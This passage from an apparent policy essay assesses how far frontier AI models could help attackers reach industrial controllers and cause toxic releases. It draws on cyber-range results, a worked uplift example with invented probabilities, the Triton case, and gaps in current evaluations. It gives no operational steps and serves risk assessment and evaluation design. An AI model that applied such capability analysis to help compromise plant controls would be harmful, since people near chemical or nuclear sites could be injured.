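Results on company networks predict, up to a point, how well a model can attack industrial systems. The version of Mythos Preview that solved Cooling Tower, an industrial range, also did better than its predecessor at The Last Ones, a company-network range. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower because of the range's office IT, so it lacked the general hacking skill to reach the industrial systems. In this case, the company-network results alone would have given a developer reasonable warning.

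A model's cyber score seems a fairly good guide to whether it can get someone to the controllers, but a poor guide to what happens after that. *PLCBench* agents often influenced a process without doing lasting harm. Frenos's results varied enormously among models that its researchers considered advanced, though refusals may explain part of the variation. The Triton attackers fell short despite being skilled hackers.

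The earlier invented example shows how much this could matter, because moderate help with process engineering would add more to the group's chance of causing a release than perfect help with hacking. Without a model, that chance was 1%. If a model as good as Astra made the break-in certain but gave no other help, the chance would rise only to 2.5%, because the last step would still fail 95% of the time. If a model instead helped only with the last step, raising its chance of success from 5% to 30%, the group's overall chance would rise to 6%.

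But the conclusion depends on the 5%, which is an invented number; no published test gives the real one. If a typical intruder at a badly run plant had a 50% chance of causing a release without advice, perfect hacking would be much more dangerous, and process advice could at most double the risk. The cyber view would then be nearly right, at least for remote attacks.

### Is process knowledge the bottleneck?

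The attackers got stuck at a password in Mexico and in the software for the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia. Neither attacker is known to have failed because they didn't understand the process, which is some evidence against the idea that process knowledge is the main obstacle. But earlier obstacles may simply have stopped them first.

Those earlier obstacles are getting weaker. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If getting in stops being the hard part, more attackers will reach a plant's controls, and process knowledge could become the bottleneck even if it has rarely been one before.

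An attacker who doesn't understand a plant's systems could still do harm. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. If the safety system works, the usual result is a shutdown like the ones that led to Triton's discovery. A toxic release would normally require the protections to fail as well, and whether they do depends on the plant's condition as much as on the attacker.

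### What no public test has measured

No public test seems to have compared people's chances of causing a release from a simulated plant with and without an AI model. RAND ran a randomised trial of this kind on hacking for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. It had 157 participants with different levels of skill, and half had access to AI tools. The tasks covered networks, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The size of any benefit on those tasks would not establish how much a model would help someone cause a release from a chlorine store.

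The AI Security Institute's ranges, *PLCBench* and Frenos's tests all concern digital attacks. They don't cover case 3, in which an insider or intruder asks a model for advice and damages the plant by hand. This is a problem for all three views, because developers who think models add nothing in this case have no more data than those who think they add a lot.

No published results include safety systems or physical containment either. A test that ends when the simulated pressure goes too high leaves out the relief valve that would open next, so it may exaggerate the danger. It may also understate the danger, because operators of real plants sometimes leave protections switched off. A test without containment would be close to useless for a nuclear site, because the containment building is the strongest reason to doubt that a remote attack would cause a large release.

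Some tools for better tests already exist. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker program lets operators of critical infrastructure make a scenario steadily harder until the AI model fails, or change one component at a time to see what difference it makes. Operators can use it to study both attack and defence. It could show which protection a model fails to get past, but only if the scenario includes protections.
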